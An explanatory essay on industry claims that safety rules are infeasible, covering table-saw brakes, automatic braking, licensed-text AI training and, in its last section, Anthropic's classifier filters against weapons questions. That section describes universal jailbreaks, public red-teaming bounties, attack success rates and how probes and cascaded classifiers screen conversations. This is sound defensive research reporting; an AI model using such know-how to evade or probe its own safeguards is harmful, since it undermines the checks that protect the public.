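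For the last stage, Puller gives a formula for the profit of one of two companies that sell the same product and each choose how much to make:

profit = (a − 2c + c')² / 9b

The company's own cost per unit is c, and its rival's is c'. The price at which nobody would buy the product is a, and b measures how quickly the price falls as the companies sell more. Suppose a is 100, b is 1 and both companies have unit costs of 40. Then 100 − 80 + 40 is 60, the square of 60 is 3,600, and dividing by 9 gives each company a profit of 400.

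Now one company, the leader, finds a way to meet a new rule for an extra 2 per unit. Its rival has only an old method, which costs an extra 10 per unit.

| Situation | Leader's unit cost | Rival's unit cost | Market price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40 | 40 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Rule, and only the leader has the cheap method | 42 | 50 | 64 | 484 | 196 |
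| Rule, and the rival copies half of the saving | 42 | 46 | 62.7 | 427 | 278 |
| Rule, and the rival copies three-quarters of the saving | 42 | 44 | 62 | 400 | 324 |
| Rule, and the rival copies the whole method | 42 | 42 | 61.3 | 374 | 374 |

If the leader keeps the method to itself, it earns 84 more than it did without a rule. Its cost rises by 2 but the market price rises by 4, which meets the test that Salop and Scheffman proposed. If the rival copies the method completely, the price rises by only 1.3 and the leader earns 26 less than it did without a rule. These figures exclude the cost of the research, which only the leader has paid.

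In the formula, a company's own cost counts twice and its rival's counts once, so the leader gains only if the rule raises its rival's cost by more than twice as much as its own. Coglianese and colleagues gave the example of a rule that adds ten dollars to one firm's costs and twenty to its competitors'. In this two-firm market, that rule would leave the first firm no better or worse off.

The figure of two applies only when there are two companies. In the same kind of market with five equal companies, the leader gains once its rivals' costs rise, on average, by more than 1.25 times as much as its own. But if rivals copy the inventor's method perfectly, the rule raises every company's costs equally and reduces everyone's profits, including the inventor's, however many companies there are.

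A patent can change this. If the leader licenses its method for a royalty of 1 per unit, the rival's cost becomes 43. The leader then makes about 387 from its own sales and 19 from royalties, slightly more than it made without the rule. Honda could hope for royalties from its engine, but Foron couldn't because it had no patent on its refrigerator. An inventor with neither a patent nor a secret gains more if the old rule stays than if it shows everyone how to meet a new one.

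Puller also simulated the game on a computer. When the regulator could change its mind, a monopoly did no research, and society got 83 per cent of the possible benefit, against 98 per cent when the regulator could bind itself. With two competing companies, society got 99 per cent even though the regulator could change its mind. Neither company stopped its research, because the other might then pull ahead and bring on a stricter rule. ITIF's review likewise lists competition within the regulated industry among its conditions for innovation.

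Copying undid much of this. When 40 per cent of each company's research leaked to the other, each did half as much, and at 80 per cent they stopped. The regulator still required a 90 per cent cut in pollution, compared with 97 per cent when nothing leaked, because in Puller's example a large cut was worth making even with the old technology. So the lack of research harmed society less than one might expect. In an industry where the old method is too expensive to require, the regulator might have no rule left to enforce.

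A large difference in companies' compliance costs can also cause problems. In Puller's model, when complying cost the rival only moderately more, the regulator kept the standard down to protect competition, and the leader had almost no reason to innovate further. When the rival's costs were much higher, the leader innovated heavily to drive it out of the market. When they were higher still, the regulator abandoned the rule. Puller warns that these results depend on the numbers and equations he chose, and he did not test them on real industries.

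A company's incentive to innovate also depends on the form of the rule. A government that taxes pollution can lower the tax when cleaning up becomes cheaper, so innovation eases the company's burden instead of adding to it. But a lower tax also helps its rivals, so a company hoping to hurt competitors would have less reason to innovate.

The model also leaves out customers who will pay for a safer product. Los Angeles County preferred Chryslers in 1964 because their exhaust was cleaner. A company with enough buyers like that can profit from a demonstration whatever happens to the rule.

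### Companies that asked for stricter rules

Puller gives the example of Whirlpool, an American appliance maker that spent heavily on designing more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency standards. An executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool believed government regulations "can be used to their competitive advantage". Maytag had an obvious motive for saying so, but in 1998 the Department of Energy was also concerned that requiring the efficiency of the leading company's refrigerators might damage competition. Whirlpool's lead made the standard look technically possible, but it also gave officials a reason not to set it too high.

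The oil company Unocal went further. In the late 1980s it began research on petrol that would produce cleaner exhaust, and in December 1990 it applied for a patent. Six months later it showed California's air regulator results suggesting that refiners could change certain properties of petrol fairly cheaply. The regulator was relying on the refining industry for such evidence, but Unocal did not tell it about the patent application. In November 1991 the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with the application, which Unocal then amended to match them more closely. In January 1995, about a year and a half before the standards took effect, Unocal announced that it would collect royalties. Courts awarded it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed.

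Unocal's evidence on feasibility may have been sound, but it hid that other companies would have to pay to use the method, which affected the claims about cost and competition. The Federal Trade Commission accused Unocal in 2003 of misleading the regulator. In 2005, when Chevron was buying Unocal, the companies agreed to stop enforcing the patents. When a company shows an official that a rule can be met, the official should ask whether anyone has applied for a patent on the method.

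These are single cases that economists picked because they fit the theory. Rebecca Perlman, a political scientist at Princeton, looked for a pattern in the American rules that set the maximum residue of each pesticide allowed on food. In *For Safety or Profit?* (2020), she tracked two decades of changes to these limits and collected the petitions that individual companies had filed. Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019) reports that, after she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics, the companies' financial interests still explained a significant part of the changes. Companies lobbied for stricter limits on their own less profitable products.

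The chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a risky pesticide that only Syngenta sold and on which it held the patent. A company can stop selling its own product without a ban, but a ban also keeps other companies from selling cheap copies once the patent expires. Farmers then have to buy something else, and the original company may have a newer, patented product to sell them.

Perlman (2023), in *How Precaution Begets Bias*, found that innovative companies had pushed for a system under which the government re-examined old pesticides, while makers of generic copies opposed it. Under that system, rules on older and less profitable pesticides became stricter than health, safety or obsolescence alone could explain. She attributes this to the companies' control of information rather than to political influence. The innovative companies were mostly revealing that an old product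 was dangerous, whereas Honda revealed that a new one was clean, but the motive is similar because both had something better to sell.

Her evidence from medicines is weaker. Companies can ask the US Food and Drug Administration to find that a discontinued drug was unsafe or ineffective, which keeps generic versions off the market. Of about 200 cases since 2000 in which somebody asked the agency why a drug had been withdrawn, nine fitted her theory, and in three of those the company got the decision it wanted. In *Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk*, a largely admiring review of her book, Winslett (2024) objects that she does not show how much of the difference between countries' rules her theory explains. The pesticide study shows that companies sometimes seek stricter rules for profit, but not that those rules were bad for the public, since a company can have a selfish reason to report a real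 danger.

### Rules that follow the best performer

A government can set a best-performer standard, a rule that automatically takes its level from what the best existing firms or products achieve. Officials then don't need to predict what an industry can invent, because someone has already reached the required level.

The United States has used this method for toxic air pollution since 1990. In an industry with at least 30 plants, Congress requires every existing plant to at least match the average performance of the best 12 per cent of those the EPA has emissions data for. New plants must match the best similar plant. The EPA may not weaken these minimums because of cost, though it may consider cost before going beyond them. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit ruled, in a case about plants that burn hazardous waste, that the minimum must reflect what the best plants achieve even if some others cannot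 reach it. The law thus largely overrides the technical and cost claims once enough plants have achieved lower emissions. It addresses the scale claim by giving existing plants up to three years to comply.

In the 20 years before 1990, the EPA regulated only seven toxic air pollutants. The 1990 law listed 189, and within about 15 years the agency had issued standards for more than 170 kinds of industrial site. The EPA estimated that these standards cut toxic emissions by about 1.7 million tons a year.

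Suppose an industry has 50 plants and the best six emit 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 units of a pollutant. The minimum standard for the other 44 is the average, 15. If the cleanest plant cuts its emissions from 10 to 4, the standard tightens only to 14. Averaging limits how much a single improvement can raise costs for other plants, including those with the same owner. But a company that owns several of the best six has more reason to worry about tightening the standard. It can keep a good result out of the average by not measuring it, unless the EPA orders a test.

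Congress anticipated some of this. The average leaves out plants that first reached the strictest recognised emission rate shortly before the EPA proposed its standard, so a company could modernise one plant without immediately tightening the rule for the rest. A plant that cut its emissions by 90 per cent before the proposal could also get six extra years to meet the final standard, which rewarded companies for acting early even if doing so did not hurt a rival.

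Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, bases each energy-efficiency target on the single best product on the market instead of an average of several. The government sets a target for each category, such as refrigerators or cars, and may add an allowance for future progress. Each manufacturer then has about three to ten years to bring the average of everything it sells in that category up to the target, so it can keep selling some inefficient models if it sells enough efficient ones. The main penalty for failure is bad publicity.

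According to government figures, the efficiency of air conditioners rose by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than the 66 per cent officials had expected. Refrigerators improved by 55 per cent in about six years, when officials had expected 30. The refrigerator figure may be unreliable, because Japan replaced the official test in 2006 after finding that refrigerators used far more electricity in homes than the test had indicated. If the figure is even roughly right, companies may have known of improvements that they had not yet put on sale when the government chose its target, but unexpectedly fast progress could also explain the result.

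A rule that bases its target on the best product on the market gives that product's maker a strong reason to delay launching it. A company with an excellent new refrigerator can launch it just after officials have surveyed the market and face an easier target for its whole range. If it launches earlier, all its competitors have to catch up, which it will welcome only if catching up is expensive for them. Japan reduced this effect by excluding some unusual technologies from the comparison. When it set fuel economy targets for 2015, it left out hybrids, although Toyota had been selling the Prius since 1997. This protected other carmakers from a target that only one or two companies could meet, but also meant that the most impressive product on the market had no direct effect on the rule.

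Economists disagree about whether a government should tie its rules to what companies can already do. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné thought this rewarded companies for stalling. *Considering how many firms can meet pollutant standards can spur green tech* (2020), a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a model by Xin Wang and colleagues in which a stricter standard becomes more likely as more companies voluntarily adopt a clean technology. In the model, this approach leads to more innovation than a rule that ignores how many companies can comply.

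Part of the difference is that Wang and colleagues model several competing companies, while Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné model only one. When one company adopts the technology, its rivals are more likely to have to follow. The technology in Wang and colleagues' model may also pay for itself, whereas research in Puller's model only makes compliance cheaper. But Wang and colleagues also found a drawback when the regulator is very quick to tighten the standard after a few companies adopt the technology. More of the other companies then adopt it, but in a fiercely competitive industry fewer may try to develop it in the first place.

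## Table saws and automatic braking, 1999–2026

Skin-sensing brakes for table saws and automatic emergency braking for cars both went on sale, but that did not settle the disputes over safety rules for either. The founder of SawStop, an American company, invented a brake in 1999 that stops a table saw's blade when it touches skin. He patented it, and it has been on sale since 2004. He was unusually open among inventors in asking for a safety rule. The US government spent years considering one that would have required such protection on every table saw, then dropped the idea in 2025. Automatic emergency braking has done better. Nearly all new American cars had some form of it by 2024, when the government set a much stricter standard, but the carmakers sued, and in November 2026 the government proposed a two-year delay.

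### How the saw stops

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table. The user pushes wood into the blade by hand, so a slip can push a finger into it. SawStop's saw puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal. The saw then releases a spring that drives an aluminium block into the teeth, and the blade stops within a few thousandths of a second and drops below the table. The user usually gets a nick, and has to buy a new block and often a new blade. Very wet wood can also set off the brake, so the saw lets users switch off the detection.

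Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* dates the invention of the brake to 1999. The inventor, Stephen Gass, was a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics. He first tried to license the brake to the large toolmakers, and when that failed, he and his partners started making saws themselves. In April 2003, more than a year before their first saw went on sale, Gass and others petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, to require such protection on all table saws.

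The commission took eight years to begin a formal rulemaking, in October 2011, according to CPSC (2025). In May 2017 it proposed that the blade must cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe, standing in for a finger, that moves towards the spinning blade at one metre per second. At that speed a finger travels 3.5 millimetres in 3.5 thousandths of a second, so the saw has about that long to stop its blade or retract it. The proposal let manufacturers choose how to meet this limit. By then SawStop had sold saws with the brake for more than a decade, including a portable model, so the technology was clearly feasible.

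A jury had already held one manufacturer responsible for leaving out such a brake. Carlos Osorio, who installed floors in Massachusetts, badly injured his hand in 2005 on a Ryobi saw that cost less than $200. He sued the manufacturer, One World Technologies, arguing that the saw was defective because it had no flesh-detecting brake, and Gass testified for him. In 2010 the jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, although it found him partly at fault, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict the next year. The company had objected that the brake would make an inexpensive, light saw expensive and heavy, but the court thought the jury was entitled to weigh that. The verdict showed that a manufacturer could have to pay damages for leaving out the brake, but it did not require any company to fit one.

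### Injuries and prices

CPSC staff estimated that American emergency departments treated 33,400 table saw injuries in 2015, of which 30,800 involved contact with the blade. Several thousand of the blade injuries were amputations, and most of the rest were cuts. SawStop said in 2024 that there were tens of thousands of severe injuries a year, costing billions of dollars, according to Woodshop News' *SawStop offers patent as CPSC considers rule*. The company's injury figure is about right if every cut that needs emergency treatment counts as severe.

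The commission's own cost estimates gave the toolmakers a reasonable argument. In 2017 its staff estimated that the rule could add $200 to $500 to the price of a small bench saw and $350 to $1,000 to that of a larger one. A saw like Osorio's would have more than doubled in price. CPSC's *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop* (2023), which Commissioner Peter Feldman sent to SawStop and its German parent company, cites a staff view that the increase could exceed $1,000 per saw. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), from the federal office that represents small businesses, called the commission's analysis of the effect on small firms deficient and asked for a new one.

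Even so, the staff estimated in 2017 that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by $625 million to $2.3 billion a year, because amputations are so expensive to treat and to live with. The rule could still make table saws too expensive for some hobbyists and small builders. SawStop's sales showed that some people would pay several hundred dollars extra for the brake, but not what it would cost on the cheapest saws or how many buyers would switch to other ways of cutting wood.

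### The patents

Patents made the competition claim much stronger, because SawStop seemed to own the only workable brake, and its competitors would have needed it. Such ownership would have ruled the brake out as the basis of a federal appliance standard. The saw rule also looked like a case of raising rivals' costs, since only SawStop could already comply.

SawStop was open about its patents, unlike Unocal, but it defended them aggressively. Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public* describes years of lawsuits that ended almost every attempt by competitors to develop something similar. Bosch, for example, brought out a saw that pulled its blade below the table without damaging it, and in 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred imports of the saw for infringing SawStop's patents. Stuart (2024), in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, reports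 that rival makers told the CPSC that SawStop had refused to license its technology. SawStop could answer that the industry had passed up a licence twenty years earlier, which may explain its attitude but would not have helped a company that needed a licence in 2024.

In November 2023 the commission published a revised proposal. Feldman had voted against it, and the CPSC minutes include his complaint that it left too many basic questions unanswered. On 28 February 2024 SawStop promised to give its patent 9,724,840 to the public on the day a rule took effect (SawStop 2024). The patent would otherwise have run until 2033, and the company said its opponents had named it as their key obstacle.

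The offer had some value, but it covered only one of more than 100 patents. In May, SawStop sued another manufacturer, Felder, whose safety system CPSC staff had identified as a possible competitor. Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper”*, took the suit as a sign of the company's true intentions. Both men were commissioners, and Feldman already opposed the rule, but their concern was reasonable, because a toolmaker would have had to invest in a new saw without knowing whether one of the other patents covered it. SawStop could have removed that uncertainty by offering to license every patent a compliant saw might need, at a published royalty.

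The commission announced in August 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, and formally withdrew it on 29 September. Feldman, by then acting chairman, said the commission would not hand "unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". In a later list of its achievements, the CPSC took credit for preventing a "would-be table saw monopoly". In ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws*, consumer advocates called the decision, which also covered several other products, "politics and cruelty".

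The monopoly argument was a sound objection to that particular rule, but it is a weaker reason for having no rule, because SawStop keeps its patents either way and can go on suing companies that try to sell a safer saw. The commission could have made the rule conditional on licences, or started it when the main patents expired. The timing of the withdrawal also owes more to politics than to new evidence about saws. The commissioners who voted for the proposal in 2023 had lost control of the agency to one who voted against it. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* describes the turmoil before the withdrawal, when a court reinstated dismissed commissioners until the Supreme Court intervened.

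### The braking standard of 2024

No single company owns automatic emergency braking. The system uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does nothing or brakes too gently. In 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 per cent of the American market promised to make a basic version standard, and they kept the promise. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, an insurer-funded safety institute, reports that even the heaviest pickups and vans covered by the promise now have the system.

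The promise covered only low speeds, though, and most deaths happen above 40 kilometres per hour (25 mph). In 2021 Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator, to require automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles. NHTSA published the rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, in May 2024, with a deadline of 1 September 2029.

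On a test track, a car must avoid a dummy vehicle that is stopped, moving slowly or braking. It must do so at up to 80 km/h (50 mph) on its own, and at up to 100 km/h when the driver also presses the brake. It must also avoid a dummy pedestrian at up to 65 km/h, in daylight and in the dark. The car gets one attempt at each test, and any contact is a failure.

NHTSA expected most cars to need only better software. It estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year, including $72 million for a second sensor on the 5 per cent of cars that lacked one, and bring benefits of $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion. Carmakers replied that many more cars would need new hardware. Even if every new car needed the second sensor at the same price, the total cost would be only about $1.7 billion. The industry's objection on cost was therefore weak, unless the hardware it had in mind cost far more than a radar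 unit.

### What the Corolla did

In 2020 NHTSA had tested 11 models, and none passed everything. In 2023 it tried six newer ones, letting each car brake by itself.

| Car | Stopped vehicle ahead: highest speed reached without any contact | Vehicle ahead braking hard, both at 80 km/h: runs without contact | Pedestrian tests, out of 12, in which the car avoided contact at the top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
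| Toyota Corolla Hybrid | 80 km/h | 2 of 5 | 12 |
| Mazda CX-90 | 60 km/h | 0 of 1 | 10 |
| BMW iX | Contact at every speed tested | 5 of 5 | 10 |
| Ford F-150 Lightning | 50 km/h | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Nissan Pathfinder | 50 km/h | 0 of 1 | 5 |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | 50 km/h | 0 of 3 | 3 |

The Corolla fell slightly short of the standard, though some press reports said it already met it. It passed every pedestrian test and all but one of the tests with another vehicle. In the test it failed, the Corolla followed 12 metres behind a vehicle at 80 km/h, a gap of about half a second, and the vehicle in front braked hard. The Corolla touched it in three runs out of five, at between 2.5 and 5.1 km/h, which is walking pace or less and would probably have left a driver unhurt. NHTSA wrote that one vehicle had avoided contact "at least once" in every required test of this kind. But the agency had refused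 to let carmakers count the best of several attempts, so the Corolla failed under NHTSA's own rule.

The BMW, though far heavier, passed the test that the Corolla failed. But in 4 of 15 runs towards a stopped vehicle, it hit the target at almost full speed, as if it had not detected it. With regenerative braking at its strongest setting, it stopped every time at speeds up to 80 km/h. So each of these tests could be passed by some car on sale, but no car could pass them all. NHTSA argued that the law requires no more than this, citing a 1972 appeals court ruling that the agency may demand improvements to existing technology and even the development of new technology.

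Pedestrian tests by IIHS, which NHTSA cites, support the same conclusion with a larger sample. Of 194 systems on 2023 models tested by day, 33 avoided the dummy in every test, as did 12 of 114 tested at night. The technical claim was therefore false for pedestrians in test conditions and very nearly false for other vehicles. But most of the market was still far from this level of performance, and about nine in ten systems tested at night hit the dummy at least once.

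### False braking, speed and time

The carmakers' best argument was that the track tests count only collisions, so a car that often braked hard for no reason would still do very well in them. Such braking can cause a rear-end crash. A car avoids more crashes if it brakes earlier, but the obstacle is then farther away and the computer is less certain what it is. Honda explained that a distant object covers fewer points in a camera's image and looks blurred, so the system may mistake a vehicle in the next lane, or one parked on a bend, for something in its path.

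NHTSA included two tests for false braking. The car must drive over a steel plate, and between two parked vehicles, without braking noticeably. Suppliers objected that a company could program a car to pass any particular test. The agency admitted that the two tests were far from comprehensive, but said well-designed systems would not have the problem and that it could treat excessive false braking as a safety defect. The agency may turn out to be right, but the Corolla's results are weak evidence of how often it would brake wrongly in years of ordinary traffic, so this part of the technical claim remains open.

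The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, also proposed that cars should have to avoid pedestrians completely only when travelling at up to 30 km/h, and at higher speeds could hit them at no more than 25 km/h. NHTSA replied that hitting a person with a car is not acceptable at any speed. Several companies asked for repeated attempts at each test, with a pass for, say, five successes out of seven. A car that avoids contact nine times in ten has a 90 per cent chance of passing a single attempt and a 97 per cent chance of passing five out of seven. Over 20 different tests, its chance of passing them all is 59 per cent with seven attempts at each and 12 per cent with one. With single attempts, a manufacturer therefore has to build a system that almost never fails if it wants to be safe from a recall.

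NHTSA had proposed that automatic braking must work at any speed, but it settled for upper limits of 145 km/h when braking for vehicles and 73 km/h for pedestrians. Above the tested speeds, a car must brake but need not avoid the crash. In the agency's example, a car with ordinary automatic braking travelling at 80 km/h must start to brake 37 metres from a stopped vehicle to avoid hitting it. If the car starts to brake at the same distance at 145 km/h, it will still hit the vehicle, but at 119 km/h, which cuts the chance of a death from almost 20 per cent to about 7 per cent.

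Suppliers disagreed about whether current technology could avoid all contact. Luminar and Adasky, which make advanced sensors and would sell more of them under a strict rule, said it could. ZF and Aptiv, which supply carmakers with braking and driver-assistance systems, said avoiding all contact was not practicable.

NHTSA had first proposed giving carmakers three years to meet most of the tests and four to meet the hardest. Carmakers asked for as many as eight, so that they could make the changes when they were already redesigning each model. NHTSA gave them five. This was the scale claim. Testing a Corolla could not settle it because, like the basic demand test of 1973, it depended on how much of the market could comply by the deadline.

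### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

Toyota had the best result of the six, but unlike Honda in 1972, it joined the Alliance and Volkswagen in petitioning NHTSA to reconsider the standard, according to a 2025 agency notice. Toyota sells many models besides the Corolla, and a rule that its rivals could meet mostly with new software would have given it little advantage over them. In November 2024 NHTSA granted the petitions in part, correcting some details of the warnings and tests. In January 2025 the Alliance asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the standard, arguing that it was practically impossible to meet with available technology.

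On 24 November 2026 NHTSA moved towards the carmakers' position. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Early tests of 2025 models had shown that cars still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. Despite the headline, the delay is so far only a proposal. It would move the main deadline to September 2031, more than seven years after the standard was published and close to the eight years carmakers had wanted. The agency also asked for evidence on false braking and on whether the standard is practicable, so it may change the standard itself as well as the deadline.

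Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary because 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That figure proves less than the group suggests, because it includes systems built for the low speeds of the 2016 promise. The group makes a better point when it notes that the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which always have to brake for themselves, although these carry more sensors than an ordinary family car.

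The results for 2025 models are evidence against a 2029 deadline, but they are hard to interpret. No carmaker had to meet the standard in 2025. NHTSA had observed in 2024 that manufacturers design their systems to pass the tests in force, and the tests in force for those cars were much easier. Carmakers would also have had less reason to hurry if they expected the government to relax the rule. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay could lead to about 700 more deaths, or fewer if many models comply early.

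## AI developers' claims of impossibility and the demonstrations that answered them, 2024–2026

OpenAI (2024), the company that makes ChatGPT, told a House of Lords inquiry in written evidence that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". In June 2025 a group of outside researchers trained two models using only text that was out of copyright or released by its owners for anyone to use. The models did about as well as others of the same size and computing budget, but far worse than the best models, so they didn't disprove OpenAI's claim about leading models.

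The demonstrations that followed were about safety, and most came from developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reduced the extra computing it needed to block questions about weapons from almost 24 per cent to about 1 per cent. This largely answers the objection that such a safeguard requires too much computing. The safeguard does not address models that misbehave without being asked to, and the evidence on that problem is newer and more limited.

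### Models trained on openly licensed text

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It learns this from an enormous amount of writing, much of which developers copy from the web. OpenAI told the Lords that it had little choice but to train on copyrighted work, because copyright covers nearly everything people write, including forum posts and scraps of code. It said that training only on books and drawings more than a century old "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not meet the needs of today's citizens.

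The Lords wanted AI companies to make more use of existing licences, according to World IP Review's *OpenAI* (2024). In May 2024 the Communications and Digital Committee, which had run the inquiry, complained that the government was "avoiding taking sides" on copyright. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, thought this amounted to endorsing what the technology companies were doing. At the time, OpenAI's critics had no strong counterexample to show ministers, because existing collections of openly licensed text were too small or too low in quality to train a good model.

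Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) set out to provide one in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They worked mostly at universities and research organisations, and the Mozilla Foundation paid for part of the project. They gathered 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including court decisions, patents, old books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and transcripts of about a million YouTube videos. After they removed duplicates and poor-quality text, 1.8 terabytes remained. They used it to train two models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Each model has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

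The table compares them with models that other developers had trained on unlicensed text. The scores are percentages, and the average covers 11 tests.

| Model | Training tokens | Average | Exam questions (MMLU) | Programming (HumanEval) | Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 19.9 | 76.2 |
| **Comma, first model** | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 36.5 | 62.6 |
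| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 26.1 | 76.2 |
| **Comma, second model** | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 43.1 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 77.0 |

With equal training, the Comma models were slightly better on average than Meta's two Llama models. The Comma models did well on exam questions and programming but poorly on everyday common sense, probably because few people put an open licence on a personal blog or a page about their hobbies. In a separate experiment, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on different collections of text. The model trained on their own collection averaged 40.8, compared with 43.7 for the one trained on the best collection of ordinary web pages. At a small scale, then, giving up unlicensed text lowered the average score by about three points.

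The last row of the table shows why OpenAI's claim survived. Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is about the same size as the Comma models and was far from the most capable model of 2025, but it beat them easily after training on 18 to 36 times as much text. The cleaned Common Pile holds only about 460 billion tokens. Training on 36 trillion would mean repeating it almost 80 times, and a model learns less from each repetition. The second Comma model was already trained on some sources up to 16 times. OpenAI's claim is about scale, as was the one about a shortage of clean engines in 1973, so a small working model cannot refute it. The text shortage may ease, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

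OpenAI's statement, read literally, was never tested, because much of the Common Pile is copyrighted. People who write Wikipedia articles or open-access papers usually keep their rights and give everyone permission to reuse the text. But Weinberg pointed out in a blog post about the collection that most open licences require credit to the author, and nobody knows how a model could credit everyone who wrote 2 trillion tokens of text. People also put open licences on work that isn't theirs. Kandpal and colleagues left out sources whose labels they distrusted, but warned that some mislabelled text probably remained.

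OpenAI could also buy licences, an option the Common Pile did not test. It told the Lords that it already had a deal with the Associated Press and expected more. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. A developer that can buy some licences could buy more, so part of what OpenAI called impossible was a matter of cost.

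### A filter for questions about weapons

Developers train their models to refuse to answer dangerous questions, such as how to make a chemical weapon. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways around this training. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous subject, because somebody building a weapon needs many answers.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence outside the model. Two smaller AI programs, called classifiers, check the user's requests and the model's answers, and stop the exchange if either looks dangerous. Anthropic first wrote a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. Claude then generated many examples of allowed and blocked requests and answers, in several languages and styles, and Anthropic trained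 the classifiers on them. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used so much computing power that Anthropic doubted it would be practical.

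The company then built a version that needed less computing and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. Without the classifiers, 86 per cent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 4.4 per cent with them. The compute overhead, or the extra computing needed to run the model with the classifiers, was 23.7 per cent. The refusal rate on ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance.

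In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack the system for a week. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but then four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company paid $55,000 in prizes. It argued that participants had an easier task than real attackers would, because they learned at once whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week. Both points are fair, but a real attacker would also have more than a week.

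The first version showed that a filter could stop most attacks, but its cost remained a strong objection. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would have to spend another $237 million to run the filter. A competitor without the filter could put that money into lower prices or better models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, all at Anthropic, conceded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the overhead and the refusals had limited the system's use.

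### A cheap check before a costly one

Anthropic announced the second version in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the filter's two separate checks with one that reads the whole exchange, because some dangerous answers look harmless to a classifier that cannot also read the question. This halved the rate at which testers found serious flaws but increased the computation the filter needed by 50 per cent.

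They then recovered the money by running the expensive classifier only on conversations that a cheaper check flagged as suspicious. The cheaper check screens every conversation, and the classifier uses its result when making the decision. The cheaper check mainly has to avoid missing real attacks. It can raise many false alarms, because each one only sends a conversation to the classifier and the user never notices.

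Suppose running the larger classifier on every conversation takes 100 units of compute. In Anthropic's first attempt at this design, a smaller AI model checked every conversation first, using about a third as much compute, and passed about a tenth of them on to the larger classifier. The total was about 33 plus 10, or 43 units, most of it used by the smaller model.

The researchers replaced the smaller model with a probe, which needs almost no extra computation. As a language model processes each token, it calculates long lists of internal numbers that it normally discards. A probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The researchers trained the probe on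 scores averaged over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word would not set it off.

With the probe screening conversations first, only about 5.5 per cent reached the more compute-intensive classifier, and total compute fell from 43 to about 5.5, the eightfold saving the researchers measured. For conversations that reach the classifier, the system combines its score with the probe's in roughly equal parts, because the two tend to make different mistakes. The system refuses about one in 110 of the conversations that the probe sends to the classifier.

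| Version of the filter | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious flaws found per 100,000 attempts | Requests refused in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, separate checks | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small model first, then costly check | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then costly check | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

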